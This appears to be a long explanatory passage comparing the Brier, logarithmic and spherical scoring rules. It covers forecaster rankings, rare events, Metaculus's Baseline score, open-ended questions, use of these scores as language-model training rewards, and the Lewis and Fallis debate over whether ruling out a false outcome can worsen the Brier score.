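| Report for A, B, C | Score against abstention | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.38 | −1.03 | 0.616 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.32 | −1.12 | 0.585 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0.500 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.577 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.20 | −1.30 | 0.470 |

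The honest report ranks first in every column, but the order of the others varies. The even split ranks above the exaggerated report of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but below it under the spherical score. Certainty in A ranks last under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but under the spherical score it ranks above the report that swaps the probabilities of A and C.

If 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are also the true frequencies, more data won't settle these disagreements. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Strict propriety guarantees only that a perfect forecaster would rank first under every strictly proper score.

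### A case where the rules disagree

The logarithmic score is local, which means it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives the eventual winner of an election 0.40 and a single rival 0.60, while another gives the winner 0.35 and each of five rivals 0.13. The first forecaster does better under the logarithmic score, but the second does better under the Brier and spherical scores.

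| Forecast | Score against abstention | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 on the winner, 0.60 on one rival | 0.28 | −0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.35 on the winner, 0.13 on each of five rivals | 0.49 | −1.05 | 0.77 |

The first forecast is better under the logarithmic score, and the second is better under the other two.

The argument for ranking the first forecaster higher, as the logarithmic score does, is that this forecaster gave the actual result a higher probability. By the rules of probability, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now trust them in the ratio 0.40 to 0.35. Adding up logarithmic scores over many questions is equivalent to multiplying these ratios together, so the difference between the two totals shows how strongly the whole record favours one forecaster over the other.

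Gambling provides another argument. Suppose a gambler divides $100 among the candidates in proportion to a forecast, and a bookmaker pays $10 for each dollar on the winner. The first forecast turns the $100 into $400, and the second turns it into $350. If the gambler stakes everything each time, the gains multiply, and the final sum depends on the total of the logarithmic scores.

The argument for the other verdict is that the first forecaster was badly wrong about the rival. Anyone who prepared for the result that forecaster thought most likely would have prepared for the wrong one, whereas the second forecaster's favourite won. The tickets used to explain the Brier score also favour the second forecaster. If a bookmaker offers 100 tickets on each candidate at evenly spaced prices up to $1, someone who follows the first forecast makes $14, after spending $18 on the losing favourite. Someone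 who follows the second makes $24.65, because tickets on the five outsiders cost them only about $4 in all.

The logarithmic score suits a gambler who spreads a fixed sum over all the outcomes, and the Brier score suits one who makes separate decisions about each outcome, but neither gambler is more rational.

### Why only the logarithm is local

With more than two outcomes, a proper score that depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred must be logarithmic, apart from a change of scale. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits the proof to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

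Suppose the score is f(p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurs, and the forecaster believes outcome i has probability bᵢ. Moving a little probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1 gains b₁f′(p₁) and loses b₂f′(p₂) in expected score per unit moved. Honesty is best only if these are equal when the report matches the beliefs, so b f′(b) must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, one belief can stay fixed while the others vary, so b f′(b) must be the same number for every possible b. The score must therefore be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant.

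With two outcomes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores each depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. All three therefore rank forecasters in the same order on any single two-outcome question, but their rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several questions.

Statisticians disagree about whether locality is desirable. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo's view that only the probability placed at or very near the truth should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. They call this "subject to debate", since meteorologists often want credit for near misses. Bröcker and Smith add that the recorded outcome may be wrong. If a language model judges the answers and sometimes makes mistakes, the natural fix is to score the probability that the forecast implies for the judge's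 verdict. That probability depends on the forecast probabilities of several outcomes, so the score is no longer local.

### Rankings on a university exam

Bickel tested how often the choice of rule matters in practice, using five years of midterm exams from a graduate course at Stanford. The exams had 15 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, and the 1,030 students gave a probability for every answer. The course used the logarithmic score, and Bickel recalculated the results with the Brier and spherical scores.

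Students' rankings over a whole exam hardly changed with the choice of score. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.991 between the Brier and logarithmic scores and 0.997 between the Brier and spherical scores. Rankings on single questions differed more. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class size if the Brier score had replaced the logarithmic one.

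With four possible answers, a student who assigns a probability of 0.60 to the right one gets a Brier skill score between 0.68 and 0.79 relative to abstention, depending on how they divide the remaining probability. A student who assigns only 0.51 to the right answer and spreads the rest evenly also scores 0.68. Bickel thinks students would consider this unfair. On one question, about three in ten of the class would have been involved in such a case under either the Brier or the spherical score.

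Bickel concludes that the logarithmic score is the better choice where rankings matter, as in exams. This follows if a fair score must never give fewer points to a student who put a higher probability on the right answer. A teacher who also wants to know whether students can rule out bad answers might reasonably disagree.

Rankings can change more in small groups. In a 1970 study of 30 weather forecasters by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, which Bickel re-examined, one person ranked 11 places higher under the Brier score than under the logarithmic score, and 15 places higher under the spherical score. In Bickel's simulations with 200 forecasters, increasing the number of outcomes from four to eight lowered the correlation between Brier and logarithmic rankings from 0.98 to 0.96.

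### Too confident or too cautious

In *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, Reason Machete examines which kind of error each rule penalizes less. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%. One forecaster says 90% and another says 70%, so both are off by 10 percentage points. The table shows how much worse each forecaster's expected score is than if they had said 80%.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
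|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.007 |
| 70% | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.011 |

When two forecasts of a yes-or-no event miss the true probability by the same amount, one because it is overconfident and the other because it is too cautious, the Brier score penalizes them equally. The logarithmic score penalizes the overconfident forecast more, and the spherical score penalizes the cautious one more. Machete proves this for any true probability other than 50%, provided the error is smaller than the probability of the less likely outcome.

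This pattern explains why the exaggerated election forecast was better than the even split only under the spherical score. It also means that a forecaster can sometimes beat a rival under the logarithmic score despite making a larger error, if that error is on the cautious side. When the true probability is 80%, a forecast of 69% loses about 0.031, while a forecast of 90% loses about 0.044.

Under all three rules, a forecaster who believes an outcome has an 80% chance still gets the best expected score by reporting 80%. The differences between the rules matter to an organizer who must choose between imperfect forecasters. The logarithmic score is the better fit if false confidence would do more damage than needless doubt, and the spherical score is better if needless doubt would do more damage.

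### Small probabilities

The scores differ most when something happens that forecasters considered very unlikely. Suppose an event occurs after one forecaster gave it a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their logarithmic scores are −4.61 and −6.91. The difference of 2.30 is more than three times the difference between giving the correct outcome 50% and giving it 100%. Their Brier skill scores, with abstention as the reference, are −0.960 and −0.996. This difference of 0.036 is only about a fourteenth of the difference between 50% and 100%.

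The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between probabilities, while the Brier score depends on the difference. A probability of 1% is ten times 0.1%, but the two differ by less than one percentage point. The Brier score therefore gives the same expected penalty for reporting 1% instead of 11% as for reporting 45% instead of 55%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the first misreport is about eight times that for the second.

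The economist Reinhard Selten argued against the logarithmic score in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). He objected that using it means taking tiny differences between small probabilities very seriously and treating a mistaken probability of zero as unforgivable. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs has an average score of minus infinity, however good their other forecasts were, and ranks below someone who gave every outcome the same probability on every question.

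Selten's positive argument for the Brier score rests on neutrality, which requires that the expected loss from using the wrong one of two theories not depend on which is right. Savage had considered the same symmetry for yes-or-no questions. Bickel reports that Selten proved the Brier score is the only one of these rules that is neutral. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss from reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1% is about twice that from reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1%. If the lower probability is zero instead of 0.1%, the expected loss is infinite for reporting zero when the truth is 1%, but about 0.01 for reporting 1% when the truth is zero.

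Neutrality is less appealing when the two mistakes have very different consequences. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) discuss an event with a true probability of 0.1%, about the chance one model gave of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 disaster. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero, which declares the earthquake impossible, has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero has an expected score of minus infinity. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

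However, the logarithmic score doesn't always make it easier to tell two forecasters of rare events apart. Serafini and colleagues compared constant forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% for each of 10,000 places and periods. With either score, the evidence clearly favoured the higher forecast only if more than 12 earthquakes occurred, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. The two scores give the same result because each forecast assigns the same probability to every question, so both scores depend only on the number of earthquakes. The two scores weight rare events differently when a test also includes ordinary questions. One surprise can then dominate the average logarithmic score, while under the Brier score it counts for little more than any other confident mistake.

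Organizers often limit the logarithmic score's penalties by banning extreme forecasts. Metaculus restricts probabilities on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the score can't fall below −6.9. But forecasters then can't report a probability of 0.01%, even if it is well founded.

### Forecasters who avoid risk

The logarithmic score's infinite penalty might lead forecasters to hedge. Strict propriety assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, but a risk-averse forecaster will accept a worse expected score to avoid a very bad result, and does so by moving the reported probabilities closer to equal.

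Bickel calculated the size of this shift for a standard model of risk aversion, with all three rules scaled so that certainty in the right answer scores 1 and equal probabilities score 0. The logarithmic score had the smallest maximum shift over a wide range of conditions, and the spherical score had the largest.

This is because hedging depends on the gap between a forecaster's score if they are right and their score if they are wrong. With two outcomes and a report of 70%, that gap is 1.22 under the logarithmic score, 1.60 under the Brier score and 1.79 under the spherical score. The logarithmic gap is larger than the Brier gap only when the report exceeds about 90%, so forecasters with less extreme reports have less at stake under the logarithmic score.

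The shifts are also small when the stakes are modest. Someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 would, roughly, just accept an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $5,000. Bickel finds that if this person is paid a fixed sum plus a multiple of the logarithmic score, the multiple can be as high as $1,400 on a yes-or-no question before any report shifts by more than three percentage points. With four outcomes, the limit is $750, and few studies pay that much.

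These results support the logarithmic score less firmly than they may appear to. Bickel acknowledges that the ranking of the rules can change if they are scaled differently, and Machete objects that people's attitudes to risk need not follow the assumed model. In a 1973 experiment that Bickel describes, Jensen and Peterson found that the choice among the three rules had little effect on people's reports and that the size of the stakes mattered more.

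### Metaculus's Baseline score

The logarithmic score has no counterpart to the score against abstention, because abstention's logarithmic score is minus infinity. Metaculus uses equal probabilities as the reference instead. For a question with N options, Metaculus defines

Baseline score = 100 × (ln pᵢ − ln(1/N)) ÷ ln N.

The Baseline score is the general skill score formula applied to the logarithmic score and multiplied by 100. The reference forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability, earns 0, and a perfect forecast earns 100. Because the reference gets the same logarithmic score whatever happens, the Baseline score is still strictly proper.

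| Election result | Baseline score | 100 × Brier skill against equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A wins (given 0.5) | 37 | 43 |
| B wins (given 0.3) | −10 | −17 |
| C wins (given 0.2) | −46 | −47 |

The two scales give similar scores for these moderate probabilities but diverge for extreme ones. On a yes-or-no question, certainty in the wrong answer scores −300 on the Brier scale, while the lowest Baseline score that Metaculus allows is −897.

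The Baseline score, like Brier skill against equal probabilities, rises when the question writer adds options that have no chance. A forecaster who gives the winner a probability of 0.5 scores 0 in a two-candidate race, but 70 if the list also includes eight candidates who cannot win.

Metaculus gives a score of 0 for the time before someone's first forecast, as if they had given every option the same probability.

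### Open-ended questions

Neither the logarithmic nor the spherical score works on open-ended questions without changes. Under the logarithmic score, an answer that the forecaster didn't name has a probability of zero, so if even one such answer turns out to be correct, the forecaster's average score is minus infinity. Any forecaster who thinks an unnamed answer might be correct therefore has an expected score of minus infinity, whatever probabilities they report for the named answers.

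Replacing minus infinity with a fixed penalty, such as −10, doesn't solve the problem. If an unnamed person wins, the penalty is the same whatever the forecaster reported, so they do best by putting all their probability on the names they have. Someone with beliefs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would report 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, hiding their belief that an unnamed person has a 0.5 chance of winning.

The spherical score has a different flaw. Multiplying every probability by the same number multiplies the square root by that number too, so the score doesn't change, as Bickel notes. If the first candidate wins, reports of (0.3, 0.1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.003, 0.001, 0.001) all score 0.90. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by leaving probability unassigned. A forecaster who abstains by giving every candidate zero has no spherical score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

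If a forecaster names only one answer, at any probability above zero, the spherical score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score then measures only accuracy, which Goel and colleagues report separately because it does not depend on the stated probabilities.

Adding a catch-all outcome, "none of the names given", partly fixes this problem. It takes whatever probability the forecaster left unassigned, so the forecast sums to 1 again. With beliefs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the catch-all gets 0.5. If someone unnamed wins, the logarithmic score is −0.69 and the spherical score is 0.83. For a fixed list of names, forecasters again get their best expected score under both rules by reporting their honest probabilities.

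But if forecasters choose the names themselves, they can name nobody, give the catch-all a probability of 1 and get a perfect score on every question. The organizer must therefore supply the list, which turns the question into a closed one.

Another possible repair is to spread the unassigned probability evenly over an agreed number of unnamed people. With 100 such people, the 0.5 left over gives each a probability of 0.005. If one of them wins, the logarithmic score is ln 0.005, or about −5.3. The forecaster then has a reason to name anyone they think has more than a 0.005 chance of winning. The difficulty is agreeing on the number, because with 10,000 people the score would be −9.9.

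The Brier score hardly depends on the number of unnamed people. Spreading a probability of 0.5 over 100 people adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squares, and spreading it over 10,000 adds even less. If one of the 100 wins, the spreading also lowers the score by 2 × 0.005 = 0.01. Leaving the probability unassigned therefore gives almost the same score as spreading it over a very long list.

### What the spherical score measures

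On an open-ended question, the spherical score shows how well a forecaster could have done under the Brier score if they had chosen the right overall level of confidence.

Suppose named outcomes with true probabilities b₁, b₂ and so on receive stated probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Write

M = b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … and L = p₁² + p₂² + …

As in the earlier analysis of negative averages, the best multiplier for the stated probabilities is M ÷ L. It gives an expected score against abstention of

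M² ÷ L = (M ÷ √L)².

M ÷ √L is the expected spherical score. The best rescaling of a forecast therefore earns an expected Brier skill, measured against abstention, equal to the square of the forecast's expected spherical score. (If the best rescaling would make the probabilities sum to more than 1, the forecaster can't submit it, and the square is only an upper limit.)

For example, let the true probabilities of three named candidates be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

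| Forecast | Expected score against abstention | Expected spherical score | Its square | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.332 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.332 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.320 | 0.102 | 0.39 |

The third forecast's expected score is negative, but it would have been 0.102 if the forecaster had multiplied every probability by 0.39. Almost all of the forecast's shortfall comes from overconfidence, and only 0.008 comes from misjudging the candidates relative to one another.

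An analyst could use the two scores together to tell these faults apart. The spherical score alone would be a poor guide for anyone who acts on the forecasts, because it gives the second forecaster a perfect score for probabilities twice as high as they should be.

### Which scores work as training rewards

The logarithmic score cannot simply replace the Brier score when a language model is trained to produce both an answer and a confidence in it. Damani and colleagues reward a correct answer with 1 point and subtract a Brier penalty for misstated confidence. They prove that any bounded proper score, meaning one whose penalties have a limit, can replace the Brier score if correct answers earn enough points. With an unbounded score, such as the logarithmic score, a wrong answer can have the highest expected reward.

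To see why, suppose the model states its confidence honestly. With the Brier penalty, as explained earlier, an answer that has probability b of being right earns b² on average. With a logarithmic penalty, the average is

b + b ln b + (1 − b) ln(1 − b).

This expected reward is 0 for an absurd answer given with zero confidence and −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. A serious answer scores higher than an absurd one only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. On harder questions, the model would score best by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

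Giving more points for correct answers would reduce the problem but not remove it. For small b, the penalty is roughly b × (1 + ln(1/b)), and the logarithm grows without limit as b approaches zero. So however many points a correct answer earns, some answers that are very unlikely to be correct will still have a lower expected reward than nonsense. The spherical score would work because it is bounded. With 1 point for a correct answer, the expected reward rises steadily from 1 to 2 as b goes from 0 to 1.

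The logarithmic score doesn't cause this problem when the model can't choose the answer. Damani and colleagues also trained separate models to judge another model's answers, using a logarithmic penalty for some and a squared penalty for others. The two versions were about equally accurate on the kinds of questions used in training. On unfamiliar questions, the logarithmic version did better after training on general knowledge, and the squared version did better after training on mathematics. Later work has kept the Brier score for rewards that cover both the answer and the confidence. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) still combines a point for correctness with a Brier penalty, though it also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

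## When ruling out a false outcome lowers the Brier score

When a forecaster learns only that one answer is wrong, their logarithmic and spherical scores always improve, but their Brier score sometimes gets worse, meaning that it rises and the score against abstention falls. The philosophers Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, argue that this disqualifies the Brier score as a measure of how accurate someone's beliefs are.

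### The argument

Their case has four premises.

1. Evidence sometimes proves one outcome false and has no bearing on the choice among the others. A forecaster who accepts it gives the false outcome a probability of zero and keeps the others in the same ratios.
2. This forecaster has made progress towards the truth.
3. A measure of accuracy must show an improvement whenever this happens. Lewis and Fallis call this requirement Elimination.
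4. The Brier score sometimes shows the opposite.

They conclude that the Brier score does not measure accuracy, at least when someone uses it to compare beliefs held at different times.

In their example, a detective knows that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder and gives them probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Tom did it. Evidence then clears Harry but doesn't bear on the other two, so the probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The detective is now more confident that Dick did it, which is false, but Dick's probability has grown by the same factor as Tom's.

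| Score | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.10 | 1.125 | Worse |
| Logarithmic | −1.95 | −1.39 | Better |
| Spherical | 0.23 | 0.32 | Better |

Lewis and Fallis find their strongest support for Elimination in science. Much scientific work consists of ruling out false hypotheses, and researchers rarely rule out every rival to the true one.

### Where the loss comes from

The detective first lowers Harry's probability to zero, which leaves a partial forecast of 1/7 and 3/7. Removing a false outcome in this way always improves the score, here by (3/7)², or 0.184. The detective then multiplies the two remaining probabilities by 7/4 so that they sum to 1. In the short form of the score, this raises the reward for Tom by 0.214, but it also raises the sum of squares, which the formula subtracts, by 0.421. The second step therefore worsens the score by 0.207, slightly more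 than the first step improved it.

The logarithmic score improves because it depends only on Tom's probability, which has gone up. The spherical score improves in the first step, which removes Harry from the sum in the denominator. The second step has no effect on it because the spherical score doesn't change when every probability grows by the same factor.

When the true outcome has two equally likely rivals, ruling one out makes the Brier score worse only if the true outcome's forecast probability was below about 15%. If the discarded outcome was very unlikely and only one other rival remains, the threshold is close to 50%. The election forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is just inside the range where the score gets worse. If B wins, learning beforehand that C has lost raises the Brier score from 0.78 to 0.781.

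A forecaster who considers all outcomes equally likely never has this problem. Lewis and Fallis reply that one piece of misleading evidence against the truth is enough to make the probabilities unequal.

They also describe a longer sequence, in which each false hypothesis starts out three times as probable as the true one and evidence eliminates the false ones one at a time. When n false hypotheses remain, the Brier score is 9n(n + 1) ÷ (3n + 1)².

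| False hypotheses left | Probability of the truth | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.030 | −3.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.055 | −2.77 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.080 | −2.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.102 | −1.95 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.125 | −1.39 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Brier score gets worse each time an investigator rules out a false outcome, except the last. An investigator who rules out nine of the ten and then stops finishes with a worse score than at the start.

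### Why a better expected score doesn't settle it

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, under any strictly proper score, people get the best expected score by updating on their evidence according to the rules of probability, which is called conditioning. Whatever the evidence shows, the forecaster will then believe the conditional probabilities, and a strictly proper score gives the best expected result to the probabilities a forecaster believes. Once the evidence has cleared Harry, the detective expects to score 0.30 better by updating than by keeping the old probabilities, in line with the earlier result on the value of evidence. The detective thinks Dick is three times as likely as Tom to be guilty, so the 0.30 is a weighted average of a 0.41 gain if Dick is guilty and a 0.02 loss if Tom is.

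Lewis and Fallis accept the proof but think it concerns what the detective should expect, whereas Elimination concerns what happened to the detective's accuracy, given that Tom did it. They add that a good expected score is worth having only if the score measures accuracy, which strict propriety doesn't guarantee. If a score gave full weight to the proposition that squirrels eat nuts and a millionth of that weight to every other proposition, it would still be strictly proper, but nobody would call it a measure of accuracy.

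The squirrel example shows that strict propriety isn't enough. But the squirrel score has an obvious flaw that the Brier score lacks, so the example doesn't show that the Brier score fails. The case against the Brier score therefore depends on Elimination itself.

A defender could say that the detective was unlucky and that good evidence can mislead, as when a careful observer suspects a bias after a fair coin lands heads five times in a row. Lewis and Fallis see two differences between the cases. Five heads can occur whether the coin is fair or biased, but evidence that rules out Harry could not have turned up if Harry were guilty. The five heads also favour one remaining hypothesis over another, while the evidence about Harry favours neither Tom nor Dick.

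### Whether the spread among false outcomes matters

The Brier score got worse because the probability the detective gave to the wrong people, at first divided between two of them, ended up on one. In a 2015 blog post, the philosophers Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield argued that this division shouldn't matter, and that accuracy should depend only on the probability someone gives to the truth and the total they give to falsehoods.

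McCutcheon defends the same view with an example in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy thinks the die has a one in three chance of showing a six, so she gives 0.1 to "tails and a six" and 0.2 to "tails and no six". Beatrice thinks the chance is one half, so she gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads and nobody rolls the die, yet Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. McCutcheon sees no good answer to Amy's complaint that she scored worse because of a die that nobody rolled.

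This standard is locality, which only the logarithmic score satisfies when there are three or more outcomes. Elimination is a weaker requirement. The spherical score satisfies it without being local, so someone can reject Knab and Schoenfield's principle and still agree with Lewis and Fallis.

Dunn (2018) takes the opposite view in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, arguing that being certain of one falsehood is a worse mistake than dividing the same probability among several, because accuracy involves giving little credence to each falsehood as well as a lot to the truth. On this view, the detective who is 75% sure that Dick did it really is less accurate than before.

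In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) now agrees that the spread matters, for the practical reason that people who may have to bet on falsehoods at unknown odds expect to lose less if they spread their probability among them. These bets are like the tickets described earlier. Suppose the detective might be offered a ticket on each suspect, paying $1 if that suspect is guilty, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $1. Clearing Harry saves the detective about 9 cents on Harry's ticket and earns about 9 cents more on Tom's, but it costs 19 cents on Dick's, because the detective will now pay up to 75 cents for a worthless ticket. This small overall loss matters to anyone who has to act on each probability separately.

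Lewis and Fallis grant that spreading probability over falsehoods can be better than concentrating it, but they object to how much weight the Brier score gives this. Their own position has the awkward implication that if the detective gives Tom no chance, moving from an even split between Dick and Harry to certainty about Dick is neutral. They amended Elimination to say so, and they admit that this is not very intuitive. The Brier score worsens from 1.5 to 2 in that case, which seems more reasonable because the detective has become certain of the wrong man.

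### Closeness to the truth

Dunn's other reply is that some false hypotheses are nearly right, so ruling one out can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are all true, and someone gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that only A is false and most of the rest to the hypothesis that only A is true. Learning that A is true rules out the first hypothesis and moves nearly all its probability to the second.

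| True proposition | Probability before learning A | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Dunn calls this a bad trade. The Brier score over the eight combinations of A, B and C also gets worse, but it doesn't measure how close each combination is to the truth. If C were false instead and the probabilities stayed the same, the person would have become more accurate about two of the three propositions, yet the Brier score would get worse by the same amount. Dunn therefore recommends scoring each proposition separately and giving the most weight to the ones that matter.

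This shows that Elimination can fail when some errors are closer to the truth than others. This reasoning doesn't apply to the case of Tom, Dick and Harry, because accusing Dick is no closer to the truth than accusing Harry. For such cases Dunn has to rely on the argument about spread.

### Ratios or differences

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, questions how Lewis and Fallis decide that evidence is neutral. They compare ratios, and by that standard the evidence was neutral between Tom and Dick. But Tom's probability rose by 11 percentage points and Dick's by 32.

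Park proposes a principle based on differences: if the true outcome's probability rises by at least as many points as any other, the score must not get worse. The Brier score satisfies it. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the changes in the probabilities, and d the change for the true outcome. The score against abstention then changes by

(d − average of the changes, weighted by the old probabilities) + (d − average of the changes, weighted by the new ones).

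Neither average can exceed the largest change, so the score cannot fall if d is the largest change. The spherical score can fall even then. For example, if the first outcome is true, it drops from 0.953 to 0.949 when beliefs change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

When someone who updates by the rules of probability rules out an outcome, the most probable remaining outcome gains the most probability. By Park's result, ruling out a false outcome therefore never worsens the Brier score when the true outcome is the most probable of those left. The result doesn't cover cases where the true outcome is improbable, such as the one Lewis and Fallis describe.

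Park also argues that ratios don't reflect how specific a claim is. Suppose someone draws a card, and a lottery goes ahead only if the card is a heart. News that the card isn't black doubles the probability of "diamond" and also that of "heart, and your ticket wins". Park thinks the news supports the second claim less because that claim is more specific. If the second claim is true, the news worsens the Brier score from 1.37 to 1.49 when the ticket has a 1% chance of winning, but improves it from 1.09 to 0.875 when the chance is 50%. Park counts this sensitivity to specificity as a virtue. Anyone who already accepts Elimination will see the 1% case as one more counterexample, so the example mainly restates the disagreement.

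### Scores that add up separate propositions

Other scores have this problem too. Philosophers who want to derive the laws of probability from accuracy need to score beliefs in propositions that can be true together, such as "Tom did it" and "Tom or Dick did it". They score each proposition as a yes-or-no question and add up the results. The versions of the logarithmic and spherical scores that work this way both violate Elimination. When the evidence clears Harry, the spherical version's total penalty rises from 1.24 to 1.37. The logarithmic version's penalty falls in that case, but it rises from 3.80 to 3.89 when beliefs of 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 become 1/7, 6/7 and 0.

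| Score | Satisfies the ratio principle | Satisfies the difference principle |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | No | Yes |
| Logarithmic | Yes | Yes |
| Spherical | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic, added over propositions | No | Yes |
| Spherical, added over propositions | No | No |

Lewis and Fallis prove that this failure occurs under every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up a separate penalty for each outcome and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. Under any such score, believing two falsehoods at one half each carries a smaller total penalty than believing one fully and the other not at all. Shifting all belief onto one of them therefore makes the score worse when the truth has a probability of zero. Because the penalties are continuous, the score also gets worse when the truth has a tiny positive probability, where Elimination requires it to improve.

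If Elimination is right, no known score supports both the laws of probability and the rule for updating on evidence. That is a problem for philosophers who hope to base both on accuracy alone. Squaring the gaps doesn't seem to be the cause of the problem, since other ways of penalizing each proposition separately have the same effect.

### Cases from the history of science

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* that such cases are common in real science. They estimate what a well-informed scientist would have believed before and after five findings.

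| Finding | Hypothesis it eliminated | Probability of the truth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey on blood flow, early 1600s | The liver constantly makes new blood | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.67 to 0.50 |
| Semmelweis on hand-washing, 1840s | Bad air causes childbed fever | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.66 to 1.81 |
| Foucault on light in water, 1850 | Light consists of Newton's particles | 0.04 to 0.05 | 1.54 to 1.81 |
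| Michelson and Morley, 1887 | The Earth moves through a stationary ether | 0.04 to 0.08 | 1.38 to 1.69 |
| Vaccine studies from 1999 | The MMR vaccine is a cause of autism | 0.45 to 0.47 | 0.555 to 0.562 |

Only Harvey's finding improved the Brier score. Michelson and Morley's experiment, for instance, left physicists more confident that the Earth drags the ether with it, when there is no ether.

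The probabilities are the authors' guesses, but the result doesn't depend on their exact values, because the score gets worse for a wide range of starting beliefs. The score can get worse even when the forecaster isn't nearly certain of something false. In the vaccine case, the remaining false hypothesis ends with a probability of only 0.53.

Giving credit for closeness to the truth solves the problem in some of these cases. Semmelweis blamed particles from corpses when the real cause was microbes, but he was right that doctors carried the disease on their hands. If all the weight goes on how the disease travels and whether microbes cause it, the penalty falls from 3.26 to 1.96. The method fails for Foucault's experiment, which moved belief from Newton's particle theory of light to Huygens's wave theory. Light has features of both particles and waves, so neither theory is clearly closer to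 the truth, and the weighted penalty still rises from 1.31 to 1.90.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that either the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy or accuracy isn't all that makes beliefs good. The second option is a serious concession for a philosopher who thinks accuracy is the only thing of value in a belief, but it makes little difference to a forecasting tournament. An organizer can agree that Foucault advanced physics and still give a poor score to someone who was 95% sure of the wrong theory.

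### What a one-day fall in the score means

The objection applies to the Brier score as a measure of accuracy, not as an incentive. The detective doesn't know that Tom did it, so the score gives them no reason to ignore the evidence about Harry.

The objection does matter to anyone who reads a chart of daily scores, because a fall from one day to the next doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake or that the news was misleading. After the question closes, an analyst can check how the probabilities moved. If the correct answer and the remaining wrong ones all grew by the same factor, the forecaster only ruled something out. The fall can still be large, approaching 0.5 when someone splits nearly all their probability evenly between two wrong answers and then eliminates one.

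Averaging over the days of a single question doesn't remove the effect. Suppose a question is open for ten days. A forecaster begins with the ten rivals of the longer sequence and correctly rules out one on each of the next nine days. If the long shot turns out to be true, the forecaster's time-weighted score against abstention is −0.06, while a forecaster who ignored all the news would have scored −0.03.

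Over many such questions, a calibrated forecaster who updates averages 0.19, and one who doesn't averages 0.07. The last surviving rival turns out to be true three times as often as the long shot, and when it is true, updating earns 0.27 and ignoring the news earns 0.10.
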